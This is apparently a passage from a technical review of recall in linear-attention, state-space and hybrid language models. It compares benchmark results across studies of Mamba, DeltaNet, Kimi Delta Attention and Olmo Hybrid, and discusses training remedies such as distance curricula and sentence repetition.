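In pretrained language models, effective state size also changed with the text. In Falcon Mamba, which has 7 billion parameters, it dropped at tokens that separate documents. Parnichkun and colleagues then trained four models with a billion parameters each. Softmax attention showed the largest changes at separators, followed by linear attention with computed gates and then with fixed gates. Plain linear attention showed none. The models ranked in the same order on predicting repeated two-token sequences. Clearing the memory between documents therefore seems useful for modeling language.

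### Learning rates and the value of each part

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) questioned experiments that remove the convolution. They found that Mamba recovers much of its recall without one when the learning rate is well chosen. Recurrent models are sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the slow weights, so a model that fails at recall without its convolution may only need a better learning rate.

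Boesch and Wee tested this in a preliminary preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed. They changed one part at a time in very small models, with one layer, about 29,000 parameters and 1,024 memory entries. The models had to recall 32 pairs with 26 possible values. The table shows accuracy with the same learning rate for all models. Most results are means over 10 training runs, but the result for Gated DeltaNet without a convolution is a mean over 20.

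| Accuracy with 32 pairs, per cent | No convolution | Convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8 | 98.3 |
| RWKV-7 | 65.3 | 99.2 |
| RWKV-7 without its correction term | 39.0 | 95.8 |
| Mamba-2, simplified program | 15.1 | 59.2 |

The crosstalk formulas predict more than 90 per cent accuracy on random pairs for a memory of this size, so the low scores are mainly due to the model failing to learn the task rather than a lack of capacity.

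The convolution raised accuracy by about 45 percentage points in both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. But at a higher learning rate, Gated DeltaNet reached 87.0 per cent without a convolution and 99.9 per cent with one, a gain of only 13 points. Mamba-2 without a convolution reached only 17.2 per cent at its best learning rate, 42 points below the version with one. Okpekpe and Orvieto's objection thus holds for Gated DeltaNet but not for Mamba-2, at least over the tenfold range of learning rates that Boesch and Wee tried. Mamba-2's failure could still come from its initial gates, which Boesch and Wee did not vary separately.

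The two RWKV-7 rows isolate the effect of correcting old content, which RWKV-7 does with a modified form of the delta rule. The correction added 26 points without a convolution and only 3 with one. Once Boesch and Wee also tuned the learning rate, both versions scored close to 100 per cent. These sequences never give a key a new value, so there is little old content to correct.

A comparison of Gated DeltaNet with plain DeltaNet shows that results from a few training runs can be misleading. After three runs, the forget gate seemed to lower the score by 32 points. After 20 runs, the averages were 51.8 per cent with the gate and 56.1 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's closing discussion still describes the drop as real.

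The Mamba-2 scores also need careful interpretation, because Boesch and Wee's own program trained less well than the official one. At the shared learning rate, the official version with the same memory size scored 86.7 per cent, and Gated DeltaNet with a convolution scored 96.7 per cent in the same session. At each model's best learning rate, the scores were 95.5 and 100 per cent. Comparing complete models at a single learning rate would therefore have exaggerated the difference between their memories.

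### Finding four pairs among distractors

In another of Boesch and Wee's experiments, each sequence started with only four pairs, followed by distracting tokens and a query at the end. Three two-layer recurrent models, including Gated DeltaNet with a convolution, scored between 1.7 and 1.9 per cent on average with sequences of 64, 128 and 256 tokens, no better than the 1.9 per cent expected from guessing. A two-layer transformer scored 100 per cent at every length.

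Boesch and Wee then changed only the training. They used a distance curriculum, which varied the gap between the pairs and the query from zero to the full length so that the model also practised on easy cases. Tests still used the full gap. On 64-token sequences, this raised Gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 2.1 to 100 per cent in a successful run. This model read the sequence in both directions, which a language model that generates text one token at a time cannot do, but a version that read only forwards also learned the task in 5 of 10 runs.

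Whether a run succeeded was largely a matter of chance. The curriculum alone produced more than 80 per cent accuracy in 7 of 10 runs. Training at the full gap, but with four graded answers per sequence instead of one, did so in 1 of 10. Combining the two methods did so in 6 of 10, so the extra answers did not help. Even a transformer with a suitable position code succeeded in only 6 of 10 runs when the gap varied in training.

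Longer sequences needed a more careful schedule. At 256 tokens, random gaps failed in all nine runs, while a gap that grew steadily during training succeeded in four of five. At 512 tokens, the steady schedule failed in all six runs, but a schedule that lengthened the gap only while accuracy stayed above 60 per cent succeeded in all six. The model and the amount of training were the same, so the limit at 512 tokens came from the schedule.

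Boesch and Wee also made the distractors reuse the original keys with new values, while the first value remained the right answer. A delta-rule layer would normally replace that value. Models that read forwards succeeded in 1 of 10 runs with random gaps and in 9 of 10 with a growing gap. One-layer models never succeeded. Deeper models may succeed because the first layer learns to mark a key as already stored, which keeps the next layer from overwriting its value, but Boesch and Wee did not look for this circuit inside the models.

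### Interference, decay, collapse and unseen lengths

Boesch and Wee blame interference for the original failure. They argue that when only one answer, at the end, is graded, a model gets too little guidance about which tokens to store, so the distractors overwrite the four pairs. Two facts fit this explanation poorly. A sequence of 64 tokens contains at most 32 separate pairs, and the same kind of memory had held that many in the earlier experiment, so a model could have stored everything and still answered well. Grading four answers instead of one should also have supplied the missing guidance, but it rarely helped.

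A rival explanation is decay, in which forget gates erase the pairs before the query arrives. Boesch and Wee reject it because accuracy did not fall with distance and because the curriculum worked without any change to the architecture. But accuracy was already at chance at 64 tokens, so it could not fall further. The curriculum's success shows that the gates can learn to preserve the pairs, which is compatible with decay early in training. If the gates start at 0.9, for instance, only 0.3 per cent of a pair's strength remains after 54 tokens, which gives training almost no signal. Starting with short gaps would let the gates learn to preserve the pairs before training moves to long ones.

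All three recurrent designs in the test had forget gates. Running a DeltaNet without gates on the same task would help show whether pairs are lost to interference or decay, because it can lose a pair only through later writes.

Parnichkun and colleagues' definition of state collapse describes these models well, because they have enough memory but fail to use it, though it does not explain why they fail. Measuring the effective state size of the failed runs would show whether the matrices had lost their content or held the wrong content, but nobody has done this.

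Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose that recurrent models can also fail when a long text puts the memory into states that never occurred in training, because the slow weights have not learned to read those states. This may matter for language models that process texts longer than their training sequences, but it cannot explain the distractor test, where the models failed at lengths they had trained on.

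The successful curriculum may also teach something narrower than general recall. Boesch and Wee report from a companion paper that a similar schedule helped language models they had converted from transformers, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. But every converted model that learned to recall the tokens used in this training did no better than chance on other tokens.

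## Recall in language models trained side by side

A layer trained only on recall can retrieve thousands of pairs, but a language model learns to recall only as far as this helps it predict text. To measure this, researchers train models with different sequence mixers on the same text and compare the models' predictions where an earlier passage contains the answer.

### Finding recall in ordinary text

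Ordinary text has no labels for the places where a model must recall something from its context, so Arora and colleagues used a simple rule in *Zoology* to find them. An associative recall (AR) hit is the second token of a two-token sequence that has already occurred in the same context, but at most 1,250 times in the training text. If an article mentions Tim Rice twice, the second "Rice" is an AR hit. The frequency limit excludes sequences such as "of the", which a model learns in training.

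The usual measure is the model's average loss on these tokens. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to it, measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model whose loss is 0.1 nats higher than another's typically gives the right token about 10 per cent less probability.

The rule is only a rough measure of recall. Some AR hits are easy to guess from the sentence alone, and the rule misses any recall that depends on a synonym or paraphrase. It also selects only places where repeating the earlier continuation is correct, so a model that repeats earlier text too readily would do well on AR hits and make its mistakes elsewhere.

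The share of tokens that are AR hits also depends heavily on the text. Arora and colleagues found a share of 6.4 per cent in the Pile. Lindqvist and Orvieto applied the same rule to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and found 1.7 per cent. On a public subset of the Pile they found 3.8 or 4.3 per cent, depending on how they split words into tokens. Losses on AR hits can therefore be compared only within a study.

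### The comparisons of 2023 and 2024

For *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues trained 17 language models on the Pile and found that AR hits accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap between attention and gated convolutions. Hyena, with 158 million parameters, had a loss of 1.61 nats on AR hits, compared with 0.77 for an attention model with 125 million. AR hits made up 6.4 per cent of tokens, so this difference of 0.84 nats added about 0.05 nats to Hyena's average loss. That was the whole gap between the two models, and Hyena was slightly better on all other tokens.

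Making Hyena larger did not solve the problem. A Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43 on AR hits, while an attention model with 70 million parameters reached 2.41. The Hyena model had also trained on five times as much text.

These results reflect a limitation of gated convolutions, their fixed filters, that linear attention doesn't share, so the 82 per cent figure should not be applied to it. The 2024 paper by Arora and colleagues on the recall-throughput tradeoff is more relevant. It compares 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on the same 10 billion tokens of the Pile. One of them, Based, is not a pure linear-attention model because it also uses softmax attention over a short window.

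| | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on AR hits | 1.74 | 1.87 | 1.96 |
| Perplexity on other tokens | 8.10 | 8.26 | 8.29 |
| FDA, per cent correct | 73.2 | 24.4 | 12.9 |
| SWDE, per cent correct | 42.0 | 30.8 | 25.9 |
| Common-sense questions, per cent correct | 47.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

In FDA and SWDE, the model reads a document and must supply a named detail from it. The documents are medical device filings in FDA and web pages in SWDE. The common-sense questions are short and require hardly any recall.

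The gap on AR hits is much smaller for Mamba than it was for Hyena. The perplexities in the table imply that about 7 per cent of the tokens were AR hits, which would then account for a little over a quarter of Mamba's overall gap. Yet the transformer answered almost six times as many FDA questions correctly as Mamba. Models with similar average loss can therefore differ greatly in how well they extract facts from a document.

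### Mamba with eight billion parameters

Small models trained on little text might not have learned to recall yet. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, tested this with models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained Mamba, Mamba-2 and a transformer on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, then trained new versions of Mamba-2 and the transformer on 3.5 trillion.

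On five standard tests of language understanding, Mamba-2 was slightly better than the transformer after training on 1.1 trillion tokens and 2.5 points better after 3.5 trillion. It was much worse than the transformer at looking up a number in a telephone book. The transformer was almost always right for books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length it had trained on. Both Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, and more training did not change this for Mamba-2.

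The wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right places. Waleffe and colleagues call this "fuzzy memory". The models had stored something about each entry but could not read it out exactly.

A lack of room in the state is an unlikely cause. Each of Mamba-2's 56 layers has a state of about a million entries. By the rough best-match estimate, one layer has room for about 42,000 random pairs with the models' vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. However, a telephone number is harder to retrieve than an MQAR value because it takes several tokens and the same digits occur in many entries. The preceding digits alone don't identify the right entry, so the model has to keep track of whose number it is copying.

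When the prompt names the person before the telephone book, a model in principle needs to store only one number. Both Mamba models did better with this order, but they still began to fail before 4,096 tokens. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on the task, would improve the results, but they didn't try it.

Another of Mamba-2's weaknesses did shrink with longer ordinary training. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions that the model answers by giving a letter. After 1.1 trillion tokens, and with five solved examples in the prompt, the transformer scored 46.3 per cent and Mamba-2 scored 29.2, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the list of options and measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer, the scores were 39.2 and 38.2 per cent. Mamba-2 had therefore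 stored nearly as much of the knowledge tested but had not learned to connect an answer to its letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7 per cent in the usual format and the transformer scored 50.1.

### Four write rules against softmax

Mamba differs from a transformer in more than its memory. To isolate the effect of the sequence mixer, Lindqvist and Orvieto put softmax attention and four linear mixers into the same surrounding block. Each model had about 340 million parameters and was trained on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with a context length of 4,096 tokens. The parameter counts differed slightly because some write rules need extra slow weights.

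The table gives softmax attention's loss on 16 million new tokens and how far each linear model's loss was above or below it. GLA stands for gated linear attention and KDA for Kimi Delta Attention. The last three rows concern single rare tokens.

| Loss in nats | Softmax | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that are not AR hits | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
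| All AR hits | 0.89 | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| AR hits, up to 511 tokens back | 0.77 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| AR hits, 512 or more tokens back | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| First mention | 5.79 | +0.06 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Second mention, 512 or more tokens back, after a different token | 5.36 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Second mention, 512 or more tokens back, after the same token | 2.41 | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.63 | +0.52 |

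On tokens that are not AR hits, the linear models do about as well as softmax attention, and Kimi Delta Attention does slightly better. On AR hits, the linear models trail softmax attention by 0.12 to 0.22 nats. The gap grows to 0.52 to 0.85 nats when a rare token returns after a long interval and follows the same token as it did the first time. There, the linear models typically give the right token only 43 to 59 per cent of the probability that softmax attention gives it.

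The gap is small when the rare token follows a different token, but softmax attention also does poorly there. Its loss is 5.36 nats, not much lower than the 5.79 for rare tokens that are new to the text. Without an exact cue, a distant mention seems to help none of these models much, so they have little room to differ.

The distance between a token and its earlier occurrence also helps to explain why average loss reveals so little about recall. About 83 per cent of the AR hits repeat something from the previous 511 tokens, and on these the linear models are only slightly worse. A fact in an FDA document, however, can be much further back.

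### How much depends on the cue

Lindqvist and Orvieto tested how much an exact cue matters, using six sets of documents and questions. In the original prompts, the document is followed by an unfinished sentence or a label for the model to complete. They replaced this ending with the four words that come right before the answer in the document. When the answer was the singer in the film *Labyrinth*, for example, the new ending was "Goblin King (played by".

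| Per cent correct | Average length in tokens | Softmax, original | KDA, original | Softmax, exact cue | KDA, exact cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 306 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DROP | 309 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 67.7 | 57.1 |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 84.0 | 70.3 |
| SWDE | 1,302 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 65.8 | 36.7 |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 18.8 |
| FDA | 2,271 | 50.5 | 12.6 | 69.5 | 14.3 |

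With the original prompts, Kimi Delta Attention matches or beats softmax attention on the three sets with short texts. The exact cue helps both models, but softmax attention gains more and leads by 10 to 14 points on those sets. Questions in ordinary wording can therefore hide a difference in recall between two models.

Text length also affects the gap. With the exact cue, softmax attention leads by 29 to 55 points on the three sets with long texts. Lindqvist and Orvieto stress that the extraction prompts in SWDE and FDA resemble the wording of the documents, which favours softmax attention. But those documents are also several times as long as most of the others, so results from the original prompts alone can't separate the effect of the cue from that of distance.

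A model may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the document. To rule this out, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer throughout each document with unrelated words of similar length, such as "Syrup Check" for "David Bowie". On 1,190 TriviaQA examples, softmax attention gave the substitute in 16.4 per cent of cases with the original prompt and in 73.8 per cent with the exact cue. Kimi Delta Attention gave it in 14.4 and 60.3 per cent. With the original prompt, both models still gave the real answer in about 14 per cent of cases, so some apparent recall on TriviaQA comes from the slow weights.

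### Copying before and after training for it

The most direct test of whether a language model uses its memory is to give it a passage twice. Lindqvist and Orvieto did this with DeltaNet and softmax attention, using web text and supplying the correct preceding token at every step. With those tokens supplied, a model can predict much of the second copy from ordinary knowledge of language, and DeltaNet got about half the tokens right without the first copy.

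With a passage of 2,048 tokens, softmax attention copied 95.4 per cent of tokens correctly and DeltaNet copied 56 per cent. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored little better than it did without the first copy. Softmax attention fell to 33 per cent, because the passage and its copy together were twice as long as the contexts it had trained on.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained both models to copy passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy rose to 99.8 per cent with the same memory size, and softmax attention's rose to 100 per cent. On passages longer than those in training, softmax attention fell to 3 per cent at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet declined more gradually, to 62 per cent at 16,384. After further training on longer passages, DeltaNet's accuracy at 16,384 tokens rose to 98 per cent.

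This is strong evidence that memory size did not cause DeltaNet's original failure. However, the training made DeltaNet good at copying but poor at language modelling. Its accuracy at predicting text with no earlier copy fell from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent.

### Why ordinary training teaches so little recall

Better recall does little to lower a model's loss under the usual training objective. If DeltaNet matched softmax attention on every AR hit, its loss would fall by 0.18 nats on 1.7 per cent of tokens, which would lower its average loss by 0.003 nats, from about 2.4. Almost any small improvement in grammar or general knowledge would lower the average more.

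The weak incentive can't be the full explanation, because softmax attention learns to copy from the same text with the same objective. Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that linear attention tends to favour recent text or to spread its weight over many tokens, which makes precise recall harder to learn. Their results show the difference in learning but do not isolate its cause.

If next-token prediction gives a model too little incentive to learn recall, researchers can add other training tasks. In *Birdie*, Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent models on a mixture of tasks instead of next-token prediction alone. The model had to copy a passage, restore shuffled or missing text, or find the words between a given start and end. A second, smaller network predicted from past results which mixture would help most, and the program adjusted the mixture during training. Half of the layers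 could also read the prompt in both directions.

Blouir and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens of text. Their main recurrent model, Hawk, has a gated vector as its state instead of a matrix of outer products, so the results apply to linear attention only by analogy. After a short fine-tuning on telephone books of 200 to 800 entries, the Hawk model trained on next-token prediction could not reliably find even one number in test books of 750 to 800 entries. When asked for one number per book, the Birdie version found it in all 1,024 test books. It became less accurate when asked for more numbers, up to 32, while transformers remained accurate.

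In a separate experiment, a simpler recurrent model learned to look up telephone numbers from the adjustable mixture but not from a fixed mixture of the same tasks. The order and proportion of the training examples mattered as well as their content, as with the distance curricula for small models.

Reading in both directions greatly improved Hawk's answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. The answers contained the right phrase in 16.6 per cent of cases after ordinary training, 27.2 per cent with the new tasks and 55.8 per cent when the model also read in both directions. The question came after the passage, so a layer reading backwards processed the question first and could then select what to store, much as a model can when it reads the prompt twice. The transformer also improved, from 63.6 to 76.1 per cent.

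Before instruction tuning, the Birdie version of Hawk scored 38.3 per cent on 21 general tests, and the version with ordinary training scored 39.1. Blouir and colleagues' first attempts to add the new tasks to a model that had already finished training failed.

### Repeated sentences and a reweighted loss

Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for a less drastic change that would keep next-token prediction and left-to-right reading. Their method, *sentence repetition*, copies stretches of text averaging 64 tokens to a point later in the same context. When the copies made up about 10 per cent of the text, the share of AR hits rose from 1.7 to 2.86 per cent. The copies provide training in recall at many distances, while most of the training text remains ordinary.

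Their other method, Thresholded LongCE, changes how much each token counts in training. It divides the probability the model gives a token with the full context by the probability it gives with at most 512 tokens of context. If this ratio is more than e (about 2.72), it becomes the token's weight, up to a maximum of 5. Otherwise, the weight is 1. For example, a token with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 gets a weight of 4, while one with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 gets a weight of 1. The weight is also 1 when the short context contains fewer than 128 tokens. The program then divides the total loss by the sum of the weights.

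This method can only strengthen recall that the model has already begun to learn. If a distant passage contains the answer but the model doesn't use it, the two probabilities are similar and the token gets no extra weight. Sentence repetition can give the model the practice at recall that it lacks.

Lindqvist and Orvieto added both methods for the last 20 per cent of training, without increasing the total amount of text. They also trained one Kimi Delta Attention model with both from the start. In the table, "extraction" is the average of SWDE and FDA, and "questions" is the average of the other four sets, all with the original prompts. Perplexity is the average over two text collections.

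| | Extraction, per cent | Questions, per cent | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four linear models, ordinary training | 15.7 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| Four linear models, both methods at the end | 34.2 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| KDA, both methods throughout | 48.9 | 36.2 | 29.6 |
| Softmax, ordinary training | 52.1 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Softmax, both methods at the end | 65.4 | 36.1 | 32.8 |

The linear models gained 18.5 points on extraction, but their perplexity worsened by about 2 points. On distant AR hits, all four then had a lower loss than softmax attention with ordinary training.

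Softmax attention also benefited from the same methods. Its lead in extraction over the average linear model narrowed only from 36 points to 31, and its lead on distant AR hits shrank by roughly a third. Better training can help a linear model match the recall of a transformer trained without these methods, but most of the difference remains when both models use them.

Using the methods from the start of training worked much better than adding them near the end. Kimi Delta Attention reached 48.9 per cent on extraction with both methods throughout training, compared with 39.1 per cent with both in only the last fifth. Perplexity rose by about the same amount in each case. In smaller models with about 60 million parameters, sentence repetition raised accuracy with exact cues by 21.4 points when used throughout training and by 8.0 points when used only in the last tenth.

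Kimi Delta Attention recalled less and predicted ordinary text worse when copies made up 58 per cent of the text than when they made up 22 per cent. Giving every AR hit five times the usual weight substantially reduced the loss on AR hits but improved extraction by only 2.6 points, which is another reason to be cautious about using AR hits to measure useful recall. Each variant was trained only once, so small differences between them mean little.

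Ordinary training does not arrive at the same solution because it minimises the average loss over all tokens, which this solution raises. With both methods at the end, Kimi Delta Attention's loss on distant AR hits fell by 0.48 nats. Those tokens are only about 0.3 per cent of the text, so this improvement lowered the average loss by about 0.001 nats, while the overall average rose by 0.054.

### Needles in a haystack

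In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the model reads a long text containing one sentence with a number, code or pair of words, and has to reproduce that item at the end. Lindqvist and Orvieto ran four versions of this test on texts of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. They counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. For three of the versions, they also scored each token separately, giving the model the correct preceding tokens.

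| Kimi Delta Attention, per cent correct | Ordinary training | Both methods at the end | Both methods throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answers, standard prompt | 37.2 | 39.3 | 54.4 |
| Complete answers, exact cue | 53.1 | 66.8 | 83.8 |
| Individual tokens | 91.9 | 95.9 | 98.1 |

Individual tests show large reversals that are not visible in the averages. One version of the test places a number in ordinary prose. With the standard prompt and 4,000 tokens, sentence repetition alone raised Kimi Delta Attention's score from 55 to 58 per cent but lowered Gated DeltaNet's from 48 to 21 and gated linear attention's from 30 to 7. On the same test, the Kimi Delta Attention model trained with both methods throughout scored 99 per cent at 2,000 tokens, 40 at 4,000 and 97 at 8,000.

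A full memory can't easily explain a failure that disappears when the text gets longer. In that model, accuracy on individual tokens was 100, 95 and 100 per cent at the three lengths, so most of the number was still available at 4,000 tokens, but the model often failed to generate the complete number on its own. Sentence repetition may contribute to such failures in other models by training them to continue an exact phrase, which is less useful when a prompt uses different words.

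### What remains open for larger models

Models with 340 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens are very small by current standards. Waleffe and colleagues' Mamba-2 had over 20 times as many parameters and over 200 times as much training text, and it still failed on short telephone books. Adding parameters and ordinary training text therefore doesn't reliably fix poor recall, at least in Mamba-2. It has a forget gate but no delta rule, and the four write rules may rank differently in models that large.

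It is also unclear how well the training remedies work in large models. A larger model has more room in its state and is trained on many more examples of recall, so it might need fewer repeated sentences and lose less general ability. Blouir and colleagues suggest that a model with 7 billion parameters might match a transformer on their telephone-book test, but they could afford to train only a 1.4-billion-parameter one. Waleffe and colleagues have released the weights of their 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2, so researchers could continue its training with repeated sentences and rerun the telephone-book test. Success would show that the large model also had unused capacity, but failure would be harder to interpret, because practice late in training helped the small models much less than practice from the start.

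## Combining fixed-size memory with exact lookup

Better training narrows the recall gap, but most of it remains when softmax attention gets the same training. Many developers therefore keep some exact lookup in the model. In a hybrid model, most layers have a fixed-size memory and the rest use softmax attention with a full key-value cache. A fact lost from the fixed-size memory can still be in the cache, so the proof that a fixed-size memory must eventually fail doesn't apply to the model as a whole.

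### The memory cost of one softmax layer in four

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that repeats a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one softmax layer. Each Gated DeltaNet layer has 30 heads, each with a 192×96 matrix, for a total of 552,960 entries. A softmax layer with 32 heads and 128-entry keys and values adds 8,192 numbers to its cache for every token, so its cache becomes larger than one Gated DeltaNet layer's matrices at the 68th token. The table compares four such softmax layers with the mixed block, at 16 bits per number.

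| Tokens in the text | Four softmax layers, MiB | Three Gated DeltaNet layers and one softmax layer, MiB |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 | 19 |
| 32,768 | 2,048 | 515 |
| 1,048,576 | 65,536 | 16,387 |

The matrices take up about 3 MiB at every length, so the one softmax layer uses almost all the mixed block's memory on long texts. The memory saving approaches a factor of four but can't exceed it. The softmax layer's computing time also still rises with the square of the text's length. A hybrid therefore needs less memory and computing time for long texts, but both still grow with length, which linear attention was meant to avoid.

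### How many softmax layers recall needs

In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models to compare six fixed-state mixers at several ratios. The larger models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues measured recall with RULER, a set of long-text tests that include finding hidden items, following chains of references and answering questions. In the table, HGRN-2 is a gated rule whose key is one minus the forget gate, and GLA is gated linear attention.

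| RULER score, per cent | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | GLA | HGRN-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No softmax layers | 32.0 | 35.6 | 14.4 | 20.3 | 25.6 |
| One per 24 fixed-state layers | 41.7 | 34.1 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 33.8 |
| One per 12 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 | 36.8 | 34.0 |
| One per 6 | 37.1 | 42.5 | 33.0 | 43.4 | 39.0 |
| One per 3 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 | 39.5 | 39.7 |

The transformer scored 42.3 per cent. On average, one softmax layer for every 24 others closed half the gap to it, and one for every three closed about five sixths. Average scores on general language tests stayed between 47.2 and 48.0 per cent at every ratio. A developer who chose the ratio by these scores, or by average loss, could easily use too few softmax layers for recall.

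Small differences in the table mean little because there was only one model per setting. DeltaNet's 6.5-point drop when the share of softmax layers roughly doubled is probably chance. Gated DeltaNet's narrow lead over the transformer at the highest share also depends on the choice of tests. It found single hidden items far more often than the transformer (87.5 against 55.9 per cent) but answered fewer questions correctly (30.0 against 41.2 per cent). The average rose by 17 per cent between the lowest and highest shares of softmax layers, although the paper's summary claims it nearly doubled.

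Of the four mixers, HGRN-2 had the second-lowest recall without softmax layers and the highest with one per six, so recall without softmax layers is a poor guide to how well a mixer will do in a hybrid. The results don't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a good hybrid needs selective gates, memory on several time scales and controlled forgetting, because they didn't remove these features one at a time. DeltaNet also matched the transformer without a forget gate, while gated linear attention didn't match it despite having a forget gate for each column.

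RetNet, whose memory fades at a fixed rate, recalled almost nothing even with softmax layers added. Those layers kept every token, which suggests that a full cache is not enough unless the model learns to use it. The study's models were limited to 4,096 tokens, so it is unclear whether the same ratios work for much longer texts.

### Both memories in one layer

A model can also combine the two memories within a layer, as Based does with its short softmax window. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (Irie, Yau and Gershman, 2025) gives each layer a DeltaNet matrix and a softmax window over the last 64 tokens. Both use the same keys, values and queries, and the layer learns how to weight their outputs. Two versions delay writing a key-value pair into the matrix until the window or the current chunk no longer covers it. The synchronous version writes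 every pair to both memories at once.

At 340 million parameters, DeltaNet alone answered an average of 17.4 per cent of questions correctly across SWDE, SQuAD and FDA, compared with 44.7 per cent for a transformer. The synchronous version averaged 19.8 per cent with a 64-token window, 25.3 per cent with 512 tokens and 40.4 per cent with 1,024. Its score on FDA rose from 17.3 to 50.1 per cent when the window grew from 512 to 1,024 tokens.

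The window that closed most of the gap was 1,024 tokens, half the transformer's 2,048-token context. Irie and colleagues conclude that precise retrieval seems to require a large window. Stacked layers could in principle pass a distant fact from window to window, but these models apparently learned to do so only to a limited extent. Their DeltaNet also had no short convolution, which may have weakened its recall.

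### Larger hybrids compared with transformers

Several groups have compared hybrids with transformers at sizes closer to those of working language models. Waleffe and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 hybrid with 8 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens. It was more accurate than the matching transformer on all 12 of the common language tests used, although it was behind on MMLU early in training.

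Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size. Olmo 3 uses full softmax attention in only a quarter of its layers and a sliding window of 4,096 tokens in the rest. Olmo Hybrid replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet, so both models have the same share of full softmax layers. The comparison therefore tests two efficient substitutes for full attention, and Gated DeltaNet needs far less memory than the sliding window, at about 1 MiB per layer.

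After ordinary training, both models were adapted to longer texts. YaRN stretches a transformer's position codes to cover longer texts, and DroPE removes the codes.

| RULER score | 4k tokens | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

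At 4k tokens, Olmo 3 leads the hybrid by 3 points. Its sliding windows cover the whole text at that length, so every layer works as full attention. The hybrid leads on longer texts. The paper's headline gain of 14.1 points at 64k tokens includes the effect of switching from YaRN to DroPE. When both models use YaRN, the gain is 6.0 points.

Olmo Hybrid also reached Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. In smaller experiments under matched conditions, the hybrid had a lower average loss. These results are reasons to use a hybrid, but they are not evidence about recall.

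*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a hybrid model more directly with full attention. The hybrid has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, and uses three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each softmax layer. The softmax layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a compressed vector for each token instead of separate keys and values for every head. All three models below were trained with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

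| Score in *Kimi Linear* | Full MLA | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Delta Attention hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |

On RULER, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored slightly below full attention and the Kimi Delta Attention hybrid scored 3 points above it, both with about a quarter of the cache. Zhang and colleagues also measured up to six times the generation speed of full attention on texts of a million tokens. Independent replication would be valuable because this is the developer's test of its own design.

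Large comparisons often don't test recall. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared Mamba-2, Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2 by swapping each into a hybrid model with 31.6 billion parameters, keeping the softmax layers the same. They scored the models on knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense, but not on recall.

### Which released models use fixed-state layers

Merrill and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen 3.5 (2026) both combine Gated DeltaNet with softmax attention. In Qwen3-Next's 48 layers, runs of Gated DeltaNet alternate with softmax layers. Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025) is another hybrid. Kimi K3 is the largest delta-rule model described here, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens. Moonshot AI's description page, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of gated MLA.

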